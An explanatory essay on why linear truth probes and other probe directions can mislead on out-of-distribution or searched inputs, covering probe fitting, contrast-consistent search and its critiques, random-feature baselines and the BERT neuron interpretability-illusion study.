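# Interpretability illusions when a probe direction is read on out-of-distribution activations

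## What a truth probe reads, and why people look for inputs that divide two probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it, without using the text the model goes on to write. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explained why such an estimate is useful. Training on human writing can lead a model to reproduce common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters miss. The model's output may therefore be false even when its internal state contains the right answer.

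A probe returns a number for any internal state, including states quite unlike those its makers tested it on. The probe's accuracy on familiar statements doesn't show what the number means for those states.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector h, called the activation or hidden state. In large models, h has several thousand entries. A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space. The projection score of an activation is the dot product w·h, which is positive when h points partly along w and negative when it points partly in the opposite direction.

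Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They used activation patching to find where the LLaMA-2 models store the relevant information. They ran a model on the Chicago statement, replaced the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Toronto statement, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swap had a large effect at only a few places, including the end of the statement and its closing full stop. Their probes therefore read the activation at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

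It is less obvious why a network would have a truth direction at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used a one-layer toy model to show one way it can arise. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, separating the two helps the network predict the next words. Their network memorised individual facts quickly and learned the linear separation only later.

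The commonest way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so that any score becomes a number between 0 and 1. Each training activation carries a label y, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and an optimiser adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This quantity grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The probe answers "true" wherever w·h + b is above zero.

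The alternative needs no optimiser. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false statements, and chooses b so that the boundary lies halfway between the two means.

The two methods can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark drew a picture of how this happens, and a two-dimensional version makes it easy to calculate. Let every activation be

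h = t(1, 0) + s(1, 1),

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is some unrelated property, say the formality of the sentence, which ranges evenly from −0.9 to 0.9 in both classes. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0) and its score is proportional to t + s. Logistic regression, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Here that means the direction (1, −1), whose score is t exactly, because the contribution of s cancels. Since s never reaches 1 in size, both probes classify every training statement correctly.

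The best choice of truth direction depends on the purpose. In this example, the logistic direction is the more reliable classifier, while the difference of means follows the line along which truth moves the activation. To classify new data from the same source, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, so the score is (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹h. Under idealised assumptions, this recovers the logistic direction. They also added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary to test whether the model would then treat the statements as true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success, the logistic direction from the city statements scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In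 the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 for the logistic direction and 0.58 for the difference of means.

Researchers still disagree about whether factual correctness lies along a single direction or spans several dimensions, as *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports.

### Three sets of activations

The smallest relevant set of activations is the probe's training distribution, which comes from the statements used to fit the probe. This set can be very small. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements.

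The natural distribution is much wider. It includes the activations produced by all ordinary text, such as news stories, recipes, code and forum arguments. The training data for a probe fitted on cities and countries covers almost none of it.

The set of reachable activations is wider still and includes every activation that some input produces, however strange the input. This set is finite because a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

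Even so, the reachable activations, meaning those that some prompt produces, are isolated points in a continuous space. An intervention, in which a researcher alters the activation directly, can easily produce one that no prompt would. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this for steering, the practice of adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Under their assumptions about the network's smoothness and its random starting weights, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches a reachable one is zero, even when the vector is a difference of class means. A steered activation might still lie close to a reachable one, a possibility they leave for later work. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the separate question of distance from the natural distribution in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions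 on neural networks*, and found measurable displacement under three popular kinds of intervention.

A searched input is one that an optimiser has found because it drives some chosen internal quantity. Its activation is reachable, because the network produces it when run on that input. But the input may still be one of the 10^47 strings that no person would write, with an activation far from anything in the natural distribution.

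### Why several candidates remain

Every statement like the Toronto one is both true and widely believed, so a probe that tracked common belief would score these statements exactly as a truth probe would. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also suggest that a probe might track close association, such as that between "Toronto" and "Canada". Inserting "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing the association, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes from a model's early layers do give reversed answers on negated statements.

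People in the past believed some claims that are false, and these claims can help show whether a probe tracks truth or belief. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play characters from the past and probed it on claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a falsehood Darwin would have accepted. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After the training, falsehoods that the character would have believed averaged 0.43, while claims true both then and now averaged 0.86. The training had raised the average for these falsehoods by only 0.05, from about 0.38. The probe may therefore respond partly to whether people have believed a claim, or it may just have difficulty classifying old scientific claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is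 to appear in text.

Human labels make the difficulty worse. On questions that people cannot check, a system trained on these labels may generalise to the answers that humans would judge true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this a natural but undesirable outcome.

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms a contrast pair, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the final word no longer gives the pair away. It then fits p = σ(w·h + b) by minimising

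[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all pairs. The squared difference makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The minimum term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Nothing in the formula fixes which end of the scale means "true", so that needs a separate decision. Over ten datasets and five models CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model would satisfy these consistency conditions.

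Burns suggested in 2022 that a model may consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as what a human would say and what the model itself believes. If so, researchers could list them all and work out what each one represents.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, challenged the premise with a short proof that any yes-or-no property of questions can meet the CCS conditions perfectly. If g is 1 when a question has the property (for example, an even number of letters) and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can output p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The squared difference is then [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0, and the minimum term is also zero because either g or 1 − g is zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

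"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" applies unsupervised methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on movie reviews with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The methods' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. The simpler clustering methods and many runs of CCS sorted the prompts by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion, though the probe might only be detecting whether the opinion word matches the answer word.

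Farquhar and colleagues disagreed with Burns about the number of truth-like features. They expected many, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) explored a similar idea by training linear probes on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to estimate beliefs from a particular agent's perspective. The proof does not settle the disagreement, because it shows what the CCS formula permits, while Burns's suggestion is about how many such features a network actually represents.

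Later work has not solved the practical problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on public statements that had both a factual rating and a political leaning. The methods were supposed to label factual correctness, but nearly all of them produced labels that matched political leaning better. Pooling many candidate predictors, in the hope that one of them tracks factual correctness, helped only partly.

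### Looking for disagreement

Two truth probes are rivals if they agree on the data used to build them but may track different things. A trusted label for the Toronto statement can't distinguish rivals, because both probes classify it as true. A label for the aether statement could distinguish them if one probe tracks truth and the other tracks what people once believed. A splitting input is one that rival probes classify in opposite ways.

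Trusted labels are hard to get wherever the truth is hard to establish, which is also where a truth probe would be most useful. If two probes disagree on one natural statement in a thousand, someone who labels statements at random will need about a thousand labels to get a single informative one. Fewer labels are needed if one first finds inputs on which the probes disagree, either by scanning text or by optimising an input until the probes diverge, and labels only those. If Burns was right about the small number of candidates, a handful of labels might be enough. For example, singling out one of eight candidates takes at least three yes-or-no labels.

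An optimiser that rewards disagreement between two probes does so whatever causes the disagreement. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that an odd string of tokens, true if one can make sense of it, has t = 1 but pushes s to −3, far outside its training range of ±0.9. The difference-of-means score, proportional to t + s, is now negative, so that probe classifies the string as false, while the logistic score is still 1, so that probe classifies it as true. The probes disagree because of the string's value on s, which represents formality, a property neither probe was supposed to measure.

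This is an artefact split, caused by activation components unrelated to what either probe is supposed to track. In a genuine split, the things the two probes track really differ on that input, as truth and Victorian belief differ about the aether. Anyone who mistakes an artefact split for a genuine one has fallen for an interpretability illusion, an interpretation that looks well supported by one test but does not describe how the network works on other inputs or without intervention. The phrase comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), who saw a seemingly consistent pattern in a language model "turn out to be a mirage". The probe outputs alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of split, because in both, one probability is above a half and the other is below it.

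## Why agreement on the training data does not fix what a direction reads elsewhere

The training data determine a probe's weights only along directions in which the training activations vary. Along any other direction, the weight depends on the fitting method or on chance, and changing it does not affect training accuracy. Two probes can therefore agree on every training statement and still assign opposite labels to an input that moves the activation along one of these other directions.

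### Directions that the training data leave free

Suppose that every training activation has the same projection score k on a direction u. Adding c copies of u to a probe's weights, for any number c, gives the training scores

(w + cu)·h + b = w·h + b + ck.

Changing the constant from b to b − ck cancels the ck added to every training activation's score, so the altered probe gives each training statement exactly the same probability as the original. On any other activation h, the two probes' scores differ by c(u·h − k), and c can be arbitrarily large.

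There are many such directions, because n activations vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. The city probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* was trained on 1,116 statements, and each activation had 4,096 entries, so the training activations did not vary at all along at least 2,981 independent directions. Along other directions, they vary so little that the data barely constrain the probe's weights. If the training activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along u, adding 10u to the weights typically moves a training score by 0.1, which changes few answers. For an input whose activation lies 5 units further along u than the training activations, the same change moves the score by 50.

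Held-out statements from the same source expose only part of this freedom. They can test directions that happened not to vary in a small training sample, but not directions along which the whole source is constant. In the city data, truth always matches common belief, and the same will hold in a fresh batch. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy on held-out labels cannot show whether a probe's score depends on some unrelated attribute. Its experiments instead edit the input text and measure which edits change the score.

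*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that several directions can carry the same information, in this case the language of a text rather than its truth. It estimated a set of directions that carry language identity and removed the activation's component along them, using h′ = h − UUᵀh, where the columns of U span those directions. The accuracy of a probe fitted before the removal fell towards chance, but a new probe fitted afterwards was nearly perfect, so a probe could also read the language from other directions.

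### What a search for disagreement rewards

For two probes A and B, the gap between their scores on an activation h is

(w_A − w_B)·h + (b_A − b_B).

Each unit of movement along d = w_A − w_B widens the gap between the two probes' scores by the same amount, however far the activation already is from the training data. An optimiser that maximises this gap therefore moves towards inputs whose activations have a large component along d. If it maximises the gap between the two probabilities instead, the gain shrinks once one probability is near 1 and the other near 0, but by then the probes already disagree.

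If the two probes give nearly equal scores across the training data, d·h is nearly constant there, so the training activations barely vary along d. The more closely the scores match, the less we can learn from the training data about what moves an activation along d. We can learn more when the probes give the same answers but different scores. In the earlier example with truth and formality, the two scores differed by the formality s on the training data.

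### How the fitting method sets the remaining weights

Most fitting methods favour small weights. L2 regularisation adds a penalty α|w|² to the loss, and weight decay, a closely related technique, shrinks the weights at each step. All the probes w + cu fit the training data equally well. If u has length 1, then for any positive α the penalty is smallest at c = −w·u, which leaves no weight along u. The difference of means also puts no weight on u, since both class means have the same score k along u.

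Without a penalty, the weights that logistic regression learns can depend on where the optimiser starts. With centred activations, plain gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of training activations, none of which has a component along u, so the weight along u keeps its starting value, whether zero or random. Adam, which was used to train the city probe, rescales the update for each entry of w separately, so its updates can have a component along u. That probe was trained for 1,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a step size of 0.001. In the common variant of weight decay that shrinks the weights directly, those settings would remove only about 10% of a starting weight along u.

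Directions with a little variation are more delicate. A least-squares probe shows why, because it has an exact formula. Let the labels be +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and describe the centred activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. If component k has variance λ_k and the class means differ by m_k along it, the probe's weight there is

w_k = m_k / [2(λ_k + α)].

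The least-squares probe divides m_k by the variance, while the difference of means uses m_k itself. Suppose a main component has variance 1 and a class difference of 1, while a minor component has variance 0.001 and a class difference of 0.01. The difference of means gives the minor component 1% of the main component's weight. Least squares without a penalty gives it ten times the main component's weight, and a penalty of α = 0.1 reduces this to about 11% of the main component's weight. As α grows further, the direction approaches the difference of means. Logistic regression has no such formula, but a penalty limits its large weights in a similar way.

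*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the direction in which a feature moves the activation and the direction of a probe that reads the feature can be almost at right angles, unless both vectors have lengths near 1. A probe w gives a feature direction v the score w·v = |w||v| cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. If v has length 1, a probe of length 1 must point along v to get a score of 1, but a probe of length 100 can get the same score with cos θ = 0.01.

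Low-variance directions can carry real signal, even though giving them small weights is a sensible default. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) split the activations of several multilingual models into the principal components that hold 98% of the variance and the remainder, then fitted probes on each part to tell ten languages apart. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, probes on the main components scored near the 10% expected by chance, while probes on the remainder scored at least 99%. The OPT and XGLM models did not show this reversal. A penalty strong enough to suppress low-variance directions would therefore discard a real signal in some models and very little in others.

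### A worked example with three coordinates

In this invented example, an activation has three coordinates. The first, t, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, s, is 1 if people generally believe the statement and −1 if they do not. The third, j, measures an irrelevant property of the text, such as unusual punctuation. In the training data, t and s are always equal and j is always near 0.

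Probe A has weights (1, 0, 0.6), so it tracks truth apart from a leftover weight on j. Probe B has weights (0, 1, −0.6), so it tracks belief apart from a leftover weight on j of the opposite sign. The last column of the table shows the smallest-weight probe that scores ±1 on the training data. Its weights are (½, ½, 0), and the difference of means points in the same direction.

| State | (t, s, j) | Probe A | Probe B | Smallest weights |
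|---|---|---|---|---|
| True training statement | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False training statement | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Common misconception | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Searched state | (1, 1, −2) | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Misconception with large j | (−1, 1, 2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The probes correctly disagree on the common misconception, because it is false but widely believed. The state found by the search belongs to a statement that is both true and believed, so the probes should agree on it. Their disagreement there is an artefact, caused only by the change in j.

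The difference between the probes is (1, −1, 1.2). If t and s stay between −1 and 1, together they contribute at most 2 to the gap between the scores. Nothing limits j in the same way, and once its size exceeds about 1.67, it contributes more than truth and belief can together. An optimiser that can find inputs with large j will gain more from them than from any misconception.

Both splits lie along directions in which the training data varied little or not at all. The misconception and the searched state are each exactly 2 units from the nearest training state, so distance alone cannot distinguish them. Measuring each direction in units of its training spread would be worse. Because t − s never varied in training and j varied slightly, the genuine split would look more extreme than the other.

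Both causes can also affect the same input. In the last row of the table, truth and belief differ, but j is large enough to reverse both answers, so probe A classifies a false statement as true and probe B classifies a believed statement as not believed. Leftover weights can also cause errors without making the probes disagree. If both probes had a weight of 0.6 on j, j would cancel out of the difference between their scores. Both would score −0.2 on the searched state, and a search for disagreement could not find this shared error.

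The smallest-weight probe is unaffected by j, but it scores 0 on every misconception because the penalty splits the weight equally between truth and belief when nothing in the training data favours either. Regularisation can remove an artefact like the dependence on j, but it cannot determine which property the probe should track.

More varied training data can help determine what a probe direction reads elsewhere. Adding labelled misconceptions to a truth probe's training set requires w_s − w_t = −1 as well as w_t + w_s = 1, which gives w_t = 1 and w_s = 0. Marks and Tegmark used the same approach to separate truth from text probability. On their city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the statement, but on the negated versions the correlation is −0.63. A probe fitted on both sets together therefore can't succeed by reading text probability.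 Added data determines the weights only along the directions in which it introduces variation. In the example, the weight on j remains undetermined no matter how many labelled misconceptions with j near 0 are added.

### Near-perfect probes on random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a probe can be accurate even when the property it reads is not one of the main axes along which the network arranges its activations. They start from an older result about random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters. With enough of these features, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth target. To read k target quantities with average squared error ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have kK²R²/(εδ) features, where K limits the size of each feature and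 R measures the complexity of the targets. A wide enough network can therefore pass a linear probe test without having learned anything about the target.

They contrast this with what they call a linear world model. Let z be the factors that generated an input, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. A network f is a linear world model of z if

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

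where ε is now a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has at most σ² times as much variance as Wz, for some small σ². Being able to read z from the activation is not enough to meet this definition. Most of the activation's variance must also come from z.

One of the three diagnostics Kutluozen and colleagues propose is reverse predictivity, which predicts the activation from the factors and reports R², the share of the activation's variance that the prediction accounts for. If an activation consists of two factors and 98 other coordinates, all uncorrelated and with equal variance, a forward probe predicts the factors with an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02. Because r independent factors cannot account for more variance than the r largest principal components, the researchers also report the reverse R² as a fraction of the share those components account for.

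Spectral concentration measures how close those r largest components are to being linear functions of the factors, after rescaling the components to equal variance. The remaining diagnostic fits a probe under one condition and tests it under another. High scores are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors.

They tested the diagnostics in a simulation with two factors drawn uniformly from a square. The factors passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions into a two-layer network. Random networks reached a forward R² near 1 once they were about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, networks trained to report the factors had a forward R² of 1.000 with or without weight decay. Their reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it, while that of random networks levelled off at about 0.2. Spectral concentration was less decisive at that width,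 since even random networks scored 0.71.

Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the effect of weight decay to its penalty on large weights. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires a large weight in the final readout, so penalizing that weight tends to make the network give the factor more variance. The simulation is consistent with this explanation, but it applied weight decay to all the network's parameters, so it does not isolate the readout's role. The mechanism also works only while the network is still learning. A penalty on a truth probe changes only the probe, because the language model's activations are already fixed.

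### Vision models fall in between

The main experiments used vision models. They were tested on SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes in two visual styles, with four people and two animals at known positions. For these positions, the image model DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one style, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% for the random one.

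Part of the forward gap came from regularisation. The random network's features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a fixed penalty shrank their weights more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's forward R² rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while the trained model's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

The probes still carried some information after a change of style, but they were less accurate. With features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the random network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. These figures were computed after subtracting each style's mean activation, which isn't possible for a single searched input because it has no population to average over. The scale of the predictions also changed between styles, and without recalibration the transfer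 R² fell as low as −58.8.

The diagnostics do not rank networks by quality. On dSprites, which shows simple shapes on a plain background, the random DINOv3 network had a reverse R² of 0.61, against 0.09 for the trained one. Factors such as position and scale account for much of the pixel variation there, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. On photographs of faces, the trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings and random ones 7% to 11%. Within the DINOv3 family on SVG-World, the largest model decoded the factors better than the smallest (forward R² of 0.914 against 0.855), but the factors explained a smaller share of its variance (reverse R² of 0.169 against 0.257).

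### Counterparts in language models

Kutluozen and colleagues expect the diagnostics to apply unchanged to language models once someone specifies the factors, but they leave that to future work. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a related measurement, the share of activation variance along the fitted truth direction at layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The share was 17% for simple city statements and roughly 0.5% to 1% for arithmetic. The average over all 4,096 independent directions would be about 0.02%, so the truth direction is prominent in the city data. But the city statements all follow one template, which removes most other variation, and the truth direction's share would probably be smaller in ordinary text. The measure also differs from reverse R², because some of the variance along a truth direction may be unrelated to truth.

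*Beyond Decodability* (2026) comes closer to reverse predictivity with an encoding probe, which reconstructs the activations of language and speech models from features such as word meaning, syntax and sound. In the speech model wav2vec2-base, the contribution of word meaning grew roughly in step with the number of dimensions used to describe it. A truth label has only one dimension, so it would explain much less of the variance than a rich description of the words, even if the model represented truth clearly.

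*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted probes for the sentiment of film reviews on every layer of the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes on every trained layer beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, which is enough for much of the task. The paper proposes a contrasting test on a property that cannot be read linearly from which words are present. Whether a statement places a city in the right country is a plausible candidate, since it depends on the pairing of city and country.

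Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) also argue, in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, that the network itself singles out a direction, because important parts of a transformer, including its output layer, read activations through fixed linear maps. If such a map extracts a feature as w_f·h, activations with the same feature value can differ only at right angles to w_f. This would make w_f a principled choice among the probes that fit the training data. In support, they trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, which suggests that linear structure need not form when no part of the network requires it.

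The theorem assumes that one linear readout, w_f, recovers the feature in every context. Whether truth has such a readout is disputed. Even if it does, a probe fitted on city statements may find w_f + cu instead.

The model's behaviour may not identify the right direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the same algebra to steering vectors. For small changes, adding v to the activation changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we cannot tell them apart by adding each one and observing the output.

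## One neuron, a different meaning in each dataset: the BERT experiment

Researchers often decide what a direction represents by reading the inputs that score highest on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and got a different answer from each collection of text they searched.

The main example is neuron 221 in the last of BERT's 12 layers. The highest-scoring sentences from the website Quora ask what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The highest-scoring sentences from Wikipedia describe historical events and begin with a date, such as 15 September 1940, when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. Those from novels describe someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions could reasonably conclude that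 neuron 221 detects questions about songs.

A neuron here is a single entry of the activation. Its value is the projection score on a direction with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else, so the same problem can arise for any direction, including a truth probe's.

### The annotation experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT-base, without further training, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia text and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often treat the final-layer activation at that marker as a summary of the sentence. This activation gave them one vector of 768 numbers per sentence.

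The BERT experiment used the ten sentences with the highest projection scores for each neuron and corpus examined. It also used the top ten sentences for random directions, and sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, such as a shared topic, phrase or length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top-scoring sentences or a random draw. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

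| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found one | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The sample is small, with five to eight neuron sets from each corpus, but the gap between top sentences and random sentences is large.

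The most important result for probes is that a random direction's top sentences looked as coherent as a neuron's, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent one particular concept. A shared theme among top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that theme. This also applies to the difference between two truth probes, w_A − w_B, which is itself a direction. If the ten sentences on which the probes' scores differ most were all about outdated science, one probe would seem to track truth and the other past belief, but a random direction could easily produce an equally clear theme.

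### Why one direction has several themes

Part of the explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. A linear classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues trained on the sentence vectors could tell with high accuracy which corpus most sentences came from. To see why this matters, write the activation of a sentence in corpus D as h = m_D + x, where m_D is the corpus average and x is the sentence's deviation from it. The projection score is then

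w·h = w·m_D + w·x.

The first term is the same for every sentence in the corpus, so the top ten depend only on how those sentences differ from one another. Suppose a direction responds both to song titles and to dates at the start of a sentence. Song titles would determine the ranking on Quora, where few questions open with a date, while dates would determine it on Wikipedia, where many sentences open with one and few quote song titles.

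This explains why the theme changes, but not why there is one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the theme mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. If the ten top sentences come from the same region of activation space, they will resemble one another even if their shared topic has nothing to do with the direction.

They tested this by comparing two sets of dot products. One set came from all pairs of top sentences for a direction. The other came from pairing each top sentence with its ten nearest neighbours in the whole activation space. If the top sentences form a tight cluster, the two sets should have similar distributions. The researchers measured the similarity with a locality score,

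L = Σᵢ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σᵢ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)),

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. The score is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms that do not overlap.

Directions in which the annotators saw a pattern had a mean score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The difference had the same sign in all four corpora but was significant at the 5% level only for Quora and the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. The scores link patterns to tight clusters, but they are so low that "primarily" seems too strong.

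The annotators probably saw some patterns that weren't there. They disagreed about 38% of the random sets, and some saw patterns much more readily than others. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

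- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences whether one started among the novels or among the Quora questions.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction carries that meaning only in the region that one dataset occupies.
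- A **local concept** is a cluster without a direction. The neighbours of "e=mc²" might be full of symbols, even though no straight line leads to steadily more sentences of that kind.

When we read a truth probe on an input found by search, we assume that the probe's direction represents a global concept. But the probe could be just as accurate on city statements if the direction represented only a dataset-level concept.

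To test whether BERT has global directions, the researchers used tokens as stand-ins for concepts. They took the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus and paired each with all 768 neurons. For each pair, they sorted a corpus's sentences by the neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted the token in each group. A pair is monotonic if the token's frequency rises through all five groups or falls through all five. Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs were monotonic, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four corpora.

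The paper gives a chance rate of 1.7%, because five groups can come in 5! = 120 orders and two of those are monotonic. That rate is for one corpus, so it shouldn't be compared with the 1.9% of pairs that passed on all four. For four unrelated corpora, the chance rate is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. Among the 702,720 pairs, we would therefore expect about 0.05 pairs to pass by chance, but roughly 13,000 did.

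A stricter baseline takes into account that about a quarter of pairs are monotonic in each corpus. If the corpora were otherwise unrelated, the product of the four rates implies that 0.5% of pairs would be monotonic in all four. The observed rate, 1.9%, is nearly four times as high. Some of that excess could arise because certain tokens are monotonic for many neurons in every corpus. It is harder to explain in this way why the trends so often have the same direction. The 1.9% includes pairs that rise in some corpora and fall in others. If the directions were unrelated, only one in eight of these pairs would have the same direction in all four corpora. In fact, 0.8% of all pairs rose in all four and another 0.8% fell in all four, which together make up more than three quarters of the 1.9%.

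BERT therefore has some directions along which a token's frequency changes in the same way in every corpus, but only about one in fourteen of the trends in a typical corpus was monotonic in all four. Trends were more consistent between similar corpora. The two Wikipedia corpora shared 10.9% of pairs, nearly all with the same sign, while Quora and the novels shared 9.2%, about 15% of them with opposite signs. The tokens with the most monotonic neurons were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", so the test is weak evidence about abstract concepts such as truth.

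Even a global direction may be hard to recognise from its top sentences. A sentence usually involves several concepts, and its neighbours may share one that the direction does not represent. A direction can also combine several concepts. If it combined ten, each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and an annotator would see no pattern.

### Outliers and the limits of the experiment

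A few unusual sentences account for many of the top scores. In the Quora corpus, only 4,551 different sentences fill the 7,680 places in the top-ten lists for the 768 neurons. The 1% of sentences furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the lists of 56 neurons, and another about songs appears in 40. The song theme of neuron 221 may therefore reflect which Quora questions have extreme activations more than anything particular to that neuron.

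Outliers do not seem to fully explain the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that it persisted when they removed either the most distant 1% or the most distant 10% of sentences, though they give no annotation counts for these checks.

The study covers one model, now old, and one token position. It examined earlier layers (2 and 7) only informally. Its annotation results cover only extreme activations, since ten sentences are about 0.005% of the novels corpus. Only the token test used the full range of activations. A truth probe has to separate statements throughout its range, including those near its boundary, and the top-activating sentences don't show how well it does so there.

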